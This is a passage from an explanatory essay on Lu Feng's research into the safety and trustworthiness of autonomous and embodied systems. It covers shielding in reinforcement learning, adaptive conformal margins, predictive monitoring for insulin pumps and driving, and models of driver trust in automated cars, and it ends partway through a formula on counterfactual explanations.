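# Lu Feng on assured autonomy and trustworthy AI

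## Who is Lu Feng, and what does she mean by assuring an autonomous system?

Lu Feng is a computer scientist and associate professor at the University of Virginia. She studies how to show that machines that act with some independence in the physical world, such as automated cars, robots and medical devices, will behave safely. She also studies how people can work with these machines without trusting them too much or too little. She uses formal methods, a branch of computer science that checks designs with mathematical proof, as well as machine learning and control engineering.

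Feng describes her early career in *Alumni Spotlight*, a profile from PRECISE, the University of Pennsylvania centre where she was a postdoctoral researcher. She took a first degree in information engineering in Beijing and a master's degree at Cambridge, then completed a doctorate in computer science at Oxford in 2014 under Marta Kwiatkowska. At Pennsylvania she worked with Insup Lee on projects including medical devices. She moved to Virginia in January 2017 to join the Link Lab, then a new research centre with engineers from several departments. Feng dates her tenure to June 2023 in the news list on her website. Several researchers publish under the name Lu Feng, and the Virginia affiliation is the surest way to tell her work from theirs.

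Feng has written little for a general audience. Her public record consists mostly of grant abstracts, talk announcements, profile pages and the many technical papers she has written with students and colleagues. One of her few interviews is in the University of Virginia's *How Much Would You Trust an Autonomous Vehicle?*, an undated news article that also features the human factors engineer Inki Kim. Readers have to infer her views from short professional texts, most of which were written to describe or fund research, and from papers whose claims she shares with her coauthors.

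### The vocabulary, with one car as the example

A car that drives itself most of the time but sometimes hands control to its driver illustrates most of the terms in this field. It is a cyber-physical system (CPS), which Feng defined in a 2025 copy of her home page as an engineered system that integrates computing devices, control and actuation, and sensing of the physical world. The car's cameras measure the road, its software selects a manoeuvre and its motors turn the wheel, which changes what the cameras measure next. Because the driver shares the task, the car is also a human-CPS, and its safety depends on both the person and the machine.

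Nobody can write all the rules for recognising a pedestrian in the rain by hand, so engineers train a neural network on recorded examples. The network is a learning-enabled component, which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, a US defence research programme, defines as one whose behaviour depends on knowledge it acquires and updates through learning while operating in a dynamic and unstructured environment.

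Learning-enabled components can model the driver as well as the road. In 2019 Feng and partners at three other universities won a grant for Safe-SCAD, a project on shared control in autonomous driving. The University of York's project page, *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, lists her as principal investigator. According to a University of Toronto summary, the prototype used an eye-tracking camera and wearable sensors for heart rate and skin response to record the driver's state. A neural network predicted how the driver would behave when taking over, and a controller used the predictions to alert the driver with lights, sounds or vibrations.

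Formal methods require a mathematical model of the system and an exact statement of what it must do. For the car, the statement might be that whenever the driver ignores a request to take over, the car stops before it reaches the obstacle. A program called a model checker then explores every situation the model allows and returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that ends in a violation. If the model includes chance, the result can be a probability. A road test samples some journeys, whereas a proof covers every journey in the model but none outside it. If the model assumes the driver reacts within ten seconds and a real driver needs fifteen, the car can crash even though the proof is valid.

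Design-time assurance is the checking that engineers do before anyone uses the car, while runtime assurance happens during the drive. The Safe-SCAD partners combined the two in a method called DeepDECS, which Calinescu describes in *Combined verification for the safety of autonomous driving*. During development, engineers measure the uncertainty in the neural network's outputs so that they can build a controller that allows for it. On the road, a further check assigns a level of trustworthiness to each prediction, and the controller responds confidently to the trustworthy ones and conservatively to the rest.

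*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) bases its research agenda on a more general runtime pattern, the Simplex architecture. A learned controller operates the system, a monitor checks it, and a simpler controller that engineers have already verified takes over when the monitor detects a violation. The car with a human driver differs because its fallback is a person, whom nobody has verified.

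Reinforcement learning is one way to produce the driving behaviour itself. A program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and over many attempts learns to favour the actions that earned more. This poses a safety problem because the program can earn a high reward while driving unsafely, and because it makes mistakes as it learns.

The last term is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of step-by-step decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward *R*(*s*, *a*), a set of observations with their probabilities, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Solving a POMDP means finding the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes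 the expected total reward, Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup>*R*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>). Because the true state is hidden, the policy must base each action on which states the observations make probable.

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021), which Feng co-wrote, builds such a model for the handover car. The model's state has four parts: the car's position, the incident ahead (none, a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck), whether the car can handle it, and how much the driver trusts the car. Trust is hidden and enters the model only through the driver's answers on a seven-point scale. The car chooses the route, and the planner has to predict whether the driver will take over. Handling a pedestrian safely earns a reward of 3, and handling an obstacle safely earns 2, because the team ranked the pedestrian as the harder task. Trust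 may rise when the driver leaves the car alone and it copes, and may fall when it fails. The choice of route therefore affects the driver's trust as well as the length of the trip.

### Assured autonomy

Assurance means evidence and argument that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Assured autonomy is the research field that tries to provide it for systems without direct human control. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from three workshops that Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin chaired in 2019 and 2020, gives a good statement of the field's aims. It defines the subject broadly, as "understanding and mitigating risks of operating autonomous systems in our society", and covers security, privacy, ethics and education as well as verification.

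Two points from Topcu and colleagues apply directly to the handover car. An assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so its makers have to state what they assumed about the environment and possible faults. Because a system that learns changes after release, verifying it at design time is probably not enough, and engineers should treat that verification as provisional and keep checking their assumptions while the system runs. Topcu and colleagues also warn that coordination between a system and its operator can itself cause failures.

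The report does not list Feng as a participant, though she and Topcu had shared a grant from the US Office of Naval Research in 2018. She does not usually use the phrase "assured autonomy". In the Pennsylvania profile, written when she was an assistant professor, she wrote of assuring the "safety, security and reliability" of cyber-physical systems. By the time of her University of Maryland seminar, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2021), she had settled on "safety and trustworthiness", which she has used ever since.

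Feng does not define trustworthiness in these short texts, but the topics she puts under the heading give some idea of what she means. Her 2021 talk covered people's trust in automated vehicles, safe reinforcement learning for robots and the monitoring of smart cities, with accountability and transparency to follow if time allowed. *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Autonomy* (Feng, 2024), a talk at the University of Texas, also began with human trust, then moved on to safety in planning and to explanation. Her choice of topics suggests that she considers a system trustworthy if it is safe and also gives the people around it good reason to rely on it.

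### The CAREER project

Feng's fullest early statement of her programme is the abstract for her CAREER award, a grant that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives to early-career researchers. She received the award in February 2020. The project, "Formal Methods for Human-Cyber-Physical Systems" (award 1942836), ran from 15 June 2020 to 31 May 2025.

Feng writes in *CAREER* that more and more systems work with human operators to combine the strengths of people and machines. Her examples are self-driving cars that occasionally need the driver's help and industrial robots that work beside people. She says the benefit to society depends on these systems being safe and reliable, and that several high-profile incidents have shown that unsafe ones can have catastrophic outcomes. Formal methods can give safety-critical systems mathematically rigorous guarantees, but their application to human-cyber-physical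 systems is "still in its infancy". The project will extend these methods to model the machine and its interactions with people together, accounting for the uncertainty and variability of human behaviour, intentions and preferences.

The step from incidents to proofs is the weakest part of the argument. Feng names no incident in the abstract, and a crash after a failed handover could be used just as well to argue for better driver training, or for cars that never hand over. The need for *joint* models is easier to defend, although she does not explain why there. Suppose one team verifies the car on the assumption that drivers respond within a fixed time, and another team measures how quickly drivers respond. Neither will capture the driver who stops looking up after watching the car cope with fifty pedestrians. The car's record changes the driver's behaviour, which determines whether the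 next handover is safe. A model has to include both car and driver to represent that loop, and the hidden trust variable in the route-planning paper is an attempt to do so.

Feng restated the project as two questions on posters for NSF's grant-holder meetings. The first is how to verify the safety of a human-CPS when human behaviour is uncertain and variable. The second is how to synthesise controllers that adapt to people's intentions and preferences and generate explanations people can understand. Verification checks an existing design, whereas synthesis derives one automatically from the requirements so that it meets them by construction.

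Both questions are worded identically on the two posters, but the papers listed as solutions differ. Feng (2022), in *CAREER*, cited the route-planning paper together with work on uncertain human preferences and on explaining the behaviour of learned policies. Feng (2024), in *CAREER*, cited papers on trust in human-robot collaboration, a new form of probabilistic model checking, and a planning method with a shield, a mechanism that blocks unsafe actions. Judging by the titles, the group gave more attention to preferences and explanation in 2022 and more to safety in 2024.

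### From human-CPS to embodied AI

The CAREER abstract does not mention AI or learning, but the first of two questions on Feng's 2025 home page concerns AI. She wrote there that engineers increasingly embed AI in cyber-physical systems (CPS), that many AI systems lack safety guarantees and can lead to catastrophic failures, and that the challenge is to provide mathematically rigorous guarantees. Her second question, how to build trustworthy human-CPS while accounting for the uncertainty of human interaction, is close to the wording of the CAREER posters.

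By June 2026, the term "cyber-physical systems" had nearly disappeared from Feng's description of her research. In *Research Overview*, she says she works on the safety and trustworthiness of "embodied AI", meaning systems that sense, reason about and act on their physical surroundings. She sets out three directions. Runtime safety architectures enforce constraints while a system operates. Work on adaptive decision-making tries to shape what a system learns, so that adaptation does not undermine its guarantees. Research on human–AI collaboration treats people as "first-class agents in the loop", whose trust and preferences change over time.

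Each of Feng's three directions of 2026 was under way within a year of her CAREER award. Her dated list of papers and grants includes a paper on runtime monitoring in smart cities accepted in August 2017, a grant on trust between people and autonomous vehicles in March 2018, and a paper on shields for reinforcement learning accepted in December 2020. The list therefore does not support reading this sequence as a move from people to AI, or from proof to monitoring. A grant abstract also describes only one project, so the absence of AI from it is little evidence of what else its author was doing.

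Others use the new noun too. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) drew its agenda from a programme on embodied AI at that year's conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Corina Pasareanu, who co-wrote it, had been Feng's partner on Safe-SCAD. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that funds Feng's work, uses the same wording in its profile of her, *Lu Feng*.

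One difference goes beyond vocabulary. In both 2020 and 2025 Feng wrote of mathematically rigorous guarantees, but she doesn't use that phrase in the 2026 overview. There she writes that "offline guarantees are insufficient" in changing physical and human environments, and that safety needs continuous assurance rather than a single verification at design time. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that failing sensors, unforeseen surroundings or changes in how people behave can invalidate the assumptions behind a proof. The overview still includes formal methods, which provide specifications for learning and logical rules that the system enforces as it runs. In the handover car, engineers would still prove that the car stops in time if the driver responds within ten seconds, but the car would also have to check on every journey whether this driver is likely to respond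 that quickly.

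## What guarantees does Feng seek for systems that learn?

Feng called for mathematically rigorous guarantees in 2025, and in 2026 she held that offline guarantees are insufficient. These positions are compatible because a proof holds only under the assumptions of its model. Suppose engineers prove that the handover car, travelling at 15 metres per second, always stops within 17 metres. On a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the braking distance is about 16 metres, so the proof holds. On ice, where the coefficient might be 0.1, the same car needs about 115 metres. Engineers cannot list every condition that departs from the model before they release the car.

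Feng still uses mathematical methods for systems that learn, but applies some of them while the system runs. She gave her reason in a conference talk, *Runtime Safety for AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Feng, 2025). AI components are harder to assure than traditional ones because they are adaptive, uncertain and driven by data. She described two runtime mechanisms, predictive monitoring to anticipate unsafe behaviour and shielding to block it.

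In her example of monitoring, a city must keep its air quality index below 100. A neural network forecasts the index for the next four hours as a range of likely values, and the monitor checks whether the whole 95% range stays under the limit. In Feng's smart-city evaluation, this monitor missed 189 violations, while one that ignored the uncertainty missed 267. Someone or something still has to act on a monitor's warning, whereas a shield acts by itself.

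### How a shield works

A shield checks each action that a learning program proposes and replaces the unsafe ones before they take effect. Topcu and others had developed the method for a single learner. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021), which Feng co-wrote, extended it to several learners that share a space.

Engineers first write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The simplest rule is □¬*unsafe*, which means the system never enters an unsafe state. For two robots in a corridor six cells long, the rule forbids them from sharing a cell or making any pair of moves that would cause them to collide when they are neighbours.

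The engineers also supply a coarse model of the environment. For the corridor, it includes only the distance between the robots and how each pair of moves changes that distance. It omits targets and rewards, which the robots still have to learn. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images might be enough to build such a model for a team of rescue robots.

A program then turns the rule and the model into a game between two players. One player, the environment, chooses what the robots observe. The other chooses the robots' moves and loses if the robots ever break the rule. Solving the game yields the winning region, the set of positions from which the robots can stay safe forever whatever the environment does. The shield allows every joint move that keeps the robots in this region and replaces any other with a safe one, changing the actions of as few robots as possible.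 If the orange robot tries to enter the blue robot's cell while the blue robot stays still, the shield keeps the orange robot where it is and gives it a small penalty so that it learns from the mistake.

When the team raised the penalty for collisions, robots using a basic learning algorithm still collided, and on two of the four maps they learned to abandon their targets. A better algorithm, CQ-learning, still averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions on each map after training, but had none on any map when a shield was added. The shield also shortened the average route on one map from 43 steps to 28, though it lengthened the average on another from 11 to 12.

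Those routes come from a central shield, which checks the moves of all robots together. Central shields scale badly because each added robot multiplies the number of joint moves and joint positions. If each robot has five possible moves, two robots have 25 joint moves, four have 625 and ten have almost ten million. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a central shield for more than two robots on these maps.

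They therefore also built factored shields, each of which checks only the robots in one block of the map. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise it waits. Four simulated agents trained for 20,000 episodes under factored shields without a collision. Unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, where they also earned more reward than the shielded agents.

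Factored shields can also forbid too much. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that a local shield that assumes worst-case behavior from every teammate can exclude the best safe joint action, and recovers that action by certifying the agents' mutual promises together. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026), shielding on small grids prevented all collisions between agents that cannot communicate, but in one three-agent setting the less restrictive shield ran out of safe actions in 41% of runs.

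### Planning when part of the state is hidden

The 2021 shields assume that the agents can observe their shared state. In 2024 Feng, Shili Sheng and David Parker extended shields to POMDPs, where part of the state is hidden. The planner they used simulates many possible futures before each move and chooses the most promising action. They required the planner to reach its goal and avoid forbidden states with probability one.

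They tried two ways of enforcing this. The planner can discard disallowed first moves before simulating, or it can cut off a simulated future as soon as that future leaves the winning region. According to Feng, both methods kept the system safe while the unshielded planner did not, and both took about as long per step. Cutting off simulated futures earned more reward. Factored shields again scaled better than central ones.

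A guarantee with probability one requires a model that includes everything that could happen, and no such model exists for a crowd of pedestrians. In another 2024 paper, written with Sheng, Parker, Pian Yu and Marta Kwiatkowska, Feng used a program that predicts where people will walk, added a margin for error around each prediction, and recomputed the winning region as the robot moved. The robot had a higher safety rate than the alternatives it was compared with and kept further from people, but it took longer to get through the densest crowd. A safety rate is weaker than a guarantee with probability one, but this one rests on more realistic assumptions. In her 2024 talk, Feng accordingly spoke of "probabilistic safety assurances in dynamic environments".

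### Adaptive Shielding

A robot's own physics can also differ from the model. *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* (Kwon, Topcu and colleagues, 2025, revised January 2026), with Feng as last author, addresses this case. It considers a robot whose behavior depends on a parameter the robot cannot observe, such as its mass, friction or damping, which changes from one episode to the next.

Safe-learning algorithms perform worse when hidden parameters vary, even if they are given those parameters. The team trained six standard algorithms on a simple simulated robot, with the physics either fixed or varying. With varying physics, total return dropped from 25.87 to 16.49 and the total penalty for safety violations rose from 18.0 to 38.41, even though the team had given the algorithms information about how the physics changed.

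The method has three parts, of which the function encoder comes first. It is a set of small neural networks *g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*k*</sub> that the team trains in advance on recorded motion under many different physical settings. It predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum:

ŝ<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *b*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) + … + *b*<sub>*k*</sub>*g*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)

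While the robot moves, the program chooses the weights *b* that best fit the motion it has just observed. If the floor is slippery, the robot slides further than usual and the weights shift. Only the weights change, so nothing needs retraining. The calculation is quick because it involves a small matrix. The robot's policy also receives the weights as extra inputs, so the robot can adapt its behaviour to the floor.

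The next part discourages unsafe behaviour during training. The learner ordinarily values an action by the reward it expects to follow, *Q*<sub>R</sub>. Kwon and colleagues add a safety term:

*Q*<sub>aug</sub> = *Q*<sub>R</sub> + α*Q*<sub>safe</sub>

In the 2026 version, *Q*<sub>safe</sub> lies between −1 and 0. It measures the share of expected future violations that comes from actions close to the one being considered. If cutting a corner accounts for 80% of the violations expected under the current policy, the term for that action is about −0.8. The weight α sets how much reward the learner may give up for safety. For policies that never violate the rule, the term is always zero, so it does not change which of them earns the most reward. This does not mean that training will find such a policy.

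The last part, the action filter, is the shield itself. When the robot is far from any hazard, the policy acts freely. When it is closer, the program samples several candidate actions from the policy and uses the function encoder to predict where each would lead. It accepts an action only if the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds *d* + 2Γ, where *d* is the required distance and Γ is a margin for prediction error. The margin is doubled because the predicted positions of both the robot and the obstacle may be wrong. The program then picks at random among the highest-scoring safe actions, or takes the least bad candidate if none is safe.

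This filter checks only one step ahead, whereas the 2021 shields covered every possible future in their model. A fast robot heading for a wall can pass a one-step check even when it is already too late to stop. Kwon and colleagues chose a single step to save computing time, and relied on the training term to reduce violations further ahead.

### From past errors to a margin

The margin Γ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose the program has recorded 19 prediction errors and the engineers accept a failure probability δ of 0.1. The method sorts the errors and takes the one in position

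*q* = ⌈(19 + 1)(1 − 0.1)⌉ = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18

so the margin is the 18th smallest error. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, the chance that it falls in the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. If the 18th smallest error is 4 centimetres, the filter requires 8 centimetres of clearance beyond *d*. A stricter target needs more data. With δ at 2%, the value in the 2025 experiments, the method needs at least 49 past errors to produce a finite margin.

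The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the errors would be just as probable in any other order. Shuffled measurements from one unchanging process meet this assumption, but a moving robot's errors generally don't, because each state depends on the one before and the policy keeps leading the robot into new situations. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version. They calibrate the margin separately in each episode, so the errors all come from the same physics, and use an adaptive variant that adjusts the margin as the robot moves. The margin does not apply during the first 100 steps of each episode, which are used to collect errors.

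The adaptive variant limits how often errors exceed the margin over a long run, but it no longer provides a guarantee for each step. With a 2% target, errors may exceed the margin on about 20 steps in 1,000, and those steps may cluster just after conditions change, when a mistake is most dangerous. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the same technique to learned safety filters and also guarantees an average rate.

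The proof by Kwon and colleagues uses a stronger assumption, that the margin covers the error with probability 1 − δ at every step. Their conclusion concerns an average, so the weaker guarantee may be enough, but they do not work through that argument. Selection adds another difficulty because the margin reflects errors on actions the robot has already taken. The filter tends to choose the candidates that look safest, and some of those look safe only because the prediction is wrong.

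### The bound and the test results

The main theorem bounds the average cost rate, which is the long-run share of steps on which the robot breaks the safety rule:

average cost rate ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

Here ε̄ is the long-run share of steps on which the filter cannot find a safe action. Suppose δ is 2%. If a safe action is always available, ε̄ is zero and the robot breaks the rule on at most 2% of steps. If none is available on a tenth of the steps, the bound rises to 11.8%. The theorem does not limit ε̄, so the bound can approach 100% in a crowded enough space.

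The paper's two abstracts describe this result differently. In May 2025 the team wrote that the mechanism satisfies probabilistic safety guarantees and yields optimal safety-compliant policies, which a reader could take to mean that the robot will probably have no accident. In January 2026 they instead linked prediction error to bounds on the average cost rate. The formula is the same in both versions, but the later wording makes it clearer that violations still happen, and how often depends on how well the program predicts.

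Kwon and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which two robots, Point and Car, reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle while avoiding hazards. The 2025 version compares it with four established algorithms, all of which received the hidden parameters that the new method had to infer. Each method trained for two million steps with three random seeds. The team then tested the trained robots with extra obstacles and with physics outside the training range. TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag achieved high rewards but often broke the rule, CPO rarely broke it but achieved lower rewards, and USL was inconsistent. The new method combined high reward with few violations across the tasks.

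The results in the appendix to the 2026 version are more mixed. The table compares PPO-Lag alone with PPO-Lag plus the safety term and a shield that samples 20 actions. Each figure is the share of steps in violation near the end of training.

| Robot and task | PPO-Lag, told the hidden parameters | With safety term and shield |
|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35% | 2.75% |
| Point, button | 2.94% | 2.67% |
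| Point, push | 1.15% | 0.82% |
| Point, circle | 13.38% | 2.03% |
| Car, goal | 3.36% | 3.43% |
| Car, button | 3.58% | 2.64% |
| Car, push | 1.14% | 1.22% |
| Car, circle | 2.57% | 0.93% |

Violations fell on six of the eight tasks, sharply on the circle tasks. Reward also fell on six. On Car's goal task, the shielded robot broke the rule slightly more often than the baseline at every sample size the team tried. Sampling more actions did not reliably help. The team blames randomness in the sampling and large prediction errors, which can make an unsafe action look safe.

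The full 2025 method took between 9% less and 14% more time per episode than TRPO-Lag, and the filter had to run its full check on 6% to 23% of steps. For the 2026 version, the extra time was about 5% to 45%. All these tests were in simulation, which Kwon and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Models and the open world

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers who helped to develop shielding, states that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". A shield can keep a drone out of every state marked as a collision, but it cannot ensure that the drone's camera recognises a building. The abstract of a lecture at ECOOP (2026), a programming conference, likewise describes the availability of an accurate world model as shielding's "central assumption". On this view, a guarantee about a model provides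 little assurance about an open world, and none that the engineers chose the right rule.

A shield needs a much smaller model than the task does. Könighofer and colleagues point out that engineers can drop every feature that does not affect safety, such as a drone's destination. A rule against collisions is also far easier to write than instructions for driving.

Feng's 2026 research statement emphasizes continuous assurance and learning shaped by formal specifications, which suggests a further reply. In Adaptive Shielding, if the floor is more slippery than expected, the predictions are wrong, the weights change and the margin widens. The program does not need advance information about how slippery the floor will be, so continuous assurance meets the objection for departures that show up as prediction errors.

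This approach offers less protection against dangers that the program never measures. The 2026 proof assumes that the robot's state contains the positions of nearby obstacles, so the robot would get no warning before hitting a glass door that its sensors miss. The function encoder is also limited to combining patterns of motion from its training data. In 2025 the team identified no specific negative social impact of the work, but they named false confidence as a risk in the revised paper.

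*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025), which is not by Feng, relies more on experts, who write a model with unknown parameters and sound rules for inferring those parameters from observations. The system starts with a tolerated probability of failure, typically about one in a million, and each inference uses up part of it. That probability covers the whole system, whereas the 2% in Feng's paper applies to single steps, so the two are not directly comparable. The stronger guarantee requires experts who can also prove the inference rules sound. Kwon and colleagues replace much of the experts' work with data and accept a looser bound.

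Both methods still require someone to write the safety rule. Shaping learning with specifications makes the system take the rule into account earlier, but the safety term and the filter both depend on a cost function that people define. In the experiments, this function covers distance from obstacles, staying inside a region and, in one additional test, a speed limit. A delivery robot could satisfy all of these and still block an ambulance. Feng does not say in the statement who should write such rules or how to check that they are complete.

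## Why does Feng treat human trust as a safety matter?

The University of Virginia interview with Feng and Inki Kim is undated, but NASA in Arabic published a translation, *ما مدى ثقتك بالسيارات ذاتية القيادة؟*, on 4 September 2018, so the interview comes from Feng's first 20 months at Virginia.

She and Kim were at an early stage of their work with a driving simulator. They planned to record participants' brain signals, eye movements, heart rate and perspiration, and to give them questionnaires. Participants would drive the simulator, sit in it while it drove itself, and drive a real car on the highway. Rides in a real autonomous vehicle would come later. Feng and Kim wanted to compare responses as participants switched between driving and being driven, and as conditions changed, for example from rain to ice.

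Feng's quoted remarks are mostly about whether people will adopt the technology. She said that experience with a system is important to developing trust, and that safety was the biggest issue in designing for trust. Without safety, she said, people "will under-trust, and just won't buy autonomous cars". The article attributes its design advice to both researchers. They thought a car should use a tone, a voice or a seat vibration to show that it has detected a cyclist and is about to move over, without overloading passengers with information. They also thought it should drive much as a person would, and respond when the passenger wants to take over.

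In that remark, safety is a way to win trust, and failure means lost sales. In the 2021 route-planning paper, Sheng and colleagues make the opposite argument, that trust affects safety. They point out that people with less trust take over from automated vehicles more often, while too much trust can be catastrophic, as in fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. This makes trust part of the safety problem for the handover car, regardless of sales.

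Feng studied human trust under an NSF grant on "cognitive trust" (award 1755784), which preceded her CAREER award. Her 2021 project slide, in *CRII*, lists questions about how to measure trust, model its evolution mathematically, explain trust-based decisions, and design a system that establishes trust. An earlier slide by Feng, also in *CRII*, included the goal of writing properties of trust as formal specifications and verifying them. The 2021 slide lists this goal under expected scientific impact instead of among the questions, and the papers on it are about route planning and explanation.

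The simulator work also went ahead. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), Sheng, Pakdamanian, Feng, Kim and colleagues had 19 people rate their trust in real time during simulated drives, and recorded their heart rate and pupil size as complementary indicators of trust.

### Trust as a hidden state

Feng opened her 2024 talk in Texas with a planning method that accounts for trust. It models the driver's trust as a hidden state in a POMDP and infers it from their behaviour.

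Here is an invented example. A car starts with a belief of 0.6 that its driver has high trust. Drivers with high trust take over at 20% of incidents, and drivers with low trust at 70%. The overall chance of a takeover is therefore

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.12 + 0.28 = 0.40

If the driver takes over, the belief that trust is high falls to 0.12/0.40 = 0.3. If the driver doesn't take over, it rises to 0.48/0.60 = 0.8.

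The planner uses the new belief to choose the next road. After a takeover, the chance of another at a similar incident is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55. If the driver didn't take over, the chance of a takeover at the next one is 0.30. Suppose one road has a pedestrian crossing that earns 3 points if the car handles it and nothing if the driver takes over. That road is worth 1.35 points on average after a takeover and 2.1 otherwise. If another road is worth a guaranteed 1.6 points, the planner should choose it only after a takeover. A full planner would also consider how each incident changes the driver's trust for the rest of the trip.

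The 2021 model instead relies on the driver's own ratings to infer trust, and uses trust to predict takeovers.

### The route experiment

Sheng and colleagues presented the study at a conference in 2021 and later extended it for a journal. To learn how trust changes, they recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person watched videos of a simulated car approaching nine incidents and chose whether to take over at each one. The next video showed either the car or a human driver dealing with the incident, and the participant then rated the car again. Trust was more likely to rise when participants did not take over, and tended to stay level or fall when they did. A model that used trust to predict takeovers fitted the data better than one that did not include trust, with log-likelihoods of −359.37 and −446.83 respectively (closer to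 zero is better).

The team then used each model to plan a route across a small map. The two routes contained the same incidents in a different order. With trust included in the model, the car met an oncoming truck, an empty road, an obstacle and a pedestrian, in that order. Without it, the car met the pedestrian first, then an empty road, the obstacle and the truck.

Twenty-two people with an average age of 23.7 tried the routes in a moving simulator, 11 on each. Those on the trust-based route earned significantly more of the planner's reward (F(1,20) = 9.14, p < 0.01). They also took over less often, generally reported higher trust and gave more favourable answers in a survey afterwards.

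The team assumed that the car could handle every incident, and a takeover earned zero points. A driver who never intervened would earn 11 points on either route, so every lost point came from a takeover. The experiment shows that the order of incidents can affect how willing people are to leave a car alone, but it does not show that either route was safer.

### Predicting hazards without measuring trust

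People also affect safety in ways that have little to do with trust. An automated insulin pump, for example, has to account for a patient's meals and metabolism. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* that safety depends on the pump, the sensor and the patient together, so checking the pump's actions alone is not enough. Feng was the last author of the paper, which appeared at a 2025 AI conference.

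The method extends the smart-city monitor, which checked whether a range of forecasts stayed within a limit. The new monitor also calculates how far the forecasts are inside or outside the limit. If blood glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL and the forecast range at some moment is 40 to 65, subtracting 70 gives a margin of −30 in the worst case and −5 in the best. For a rule that must hold throughout a period, the monitor takes the lowest worst case and the lowest best case over that period.

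A controller then uses the worst case to adjust the background insulin dose. If the margin is below −20, which means glucose might fall under 50, the controller stops the dose. For a milder predicted low it gives 80% of the usual amount, and for predicted highs it gives 120% or 150%. It can also deliver the mealtime dose early if the forecast shows no risk of a low.

Dong and colleagues tested this on 30 simulated patients. They compared the monitor with one that ignored uncertainty, and compared the adaptive controller with a standard one over seven simulated days.

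| Simulated patients | Average warning before a hazard, old and new monitor | Time in the target glucose range, standard and adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 and 23.0 minutes | 90.9% and 96.3% |
| Adolescents | 9.2 and 23.1 minutes | 80.9% and 85.2% |
| Children | 10.6 and 18.7 minutes | 63.6% and 74.8% |

The improvements in warning time and time in range were statistically significant in all three groups. The average number of hazards also fell in each group, but the drop was significant only for adults. For adolescents, warnings came earlier but the accuracy score (on a scale from 0 to 1) dropped from 0.78 to 0.71.

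The second case study simulated cautious and aggressive drivers following another car. A hazard meant braking or accelerating at 6 m/s² or more. The adaptive controller cut the average number of hazards from 4.88 to 0.51 for cautious drivers and from 4.18 to 0.52 for aggressive ones, with little loss of speed. The study measured safety only in simulation, without real patients or drivers, and did not measure trust.

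### Explanations as control signals

In her 2026 research statement, Feng describes treating explanations and trust calibration as "runtime control signals". Trust calibration means matching a person's reliance on a system to what the system can do. A controller sends a control signal to change the behaviour of whatever it controls, as the insulin controller does when it changes a dose. Feng applies this idea to people, because an explanation given at the right moment can change what a person does next.

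The statement does not describe a mechanism, but it is easy to imagine one for the handover car. The car could estimate how much the driver trusts it and compare this with its chance of handling the next incident. If the driver is nervous about a crossing that the car handles well, the display shows that the car has detected the pedestrian and is braking. If the driver is reading as the car approaches a junction where its cameras often fail, the car warns the driver to get ready. The seat vibration in the 2018 interview resembles the reassuring message, but the article's advice includes nothing like the warning, which is meant to lower trust.

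To choose between these messages, the car needs a current estimate of this driver's trust and a good estimate of its own ability. In 2021 Sheng and colleagues listed measuring and calibrating an individual driver's trust in real time as an unsolved problem. Engineers also need to know how an explanation affects the person who receives it.

Two papers from 2025 deal with the explanations themselves. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a small change to a sequence of actions that would have led to a better result. For an hour of insulin doses *a*<sub>*t*</sub> and an alternative *a*′<sub>*t*</sub>, they measure the size of the change as

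*D* = Σ |*a*<sub>*t*</sub> − *a*′<sub>*t*</sub>| / (|*a*<sub>*t*</sub>| + δ)

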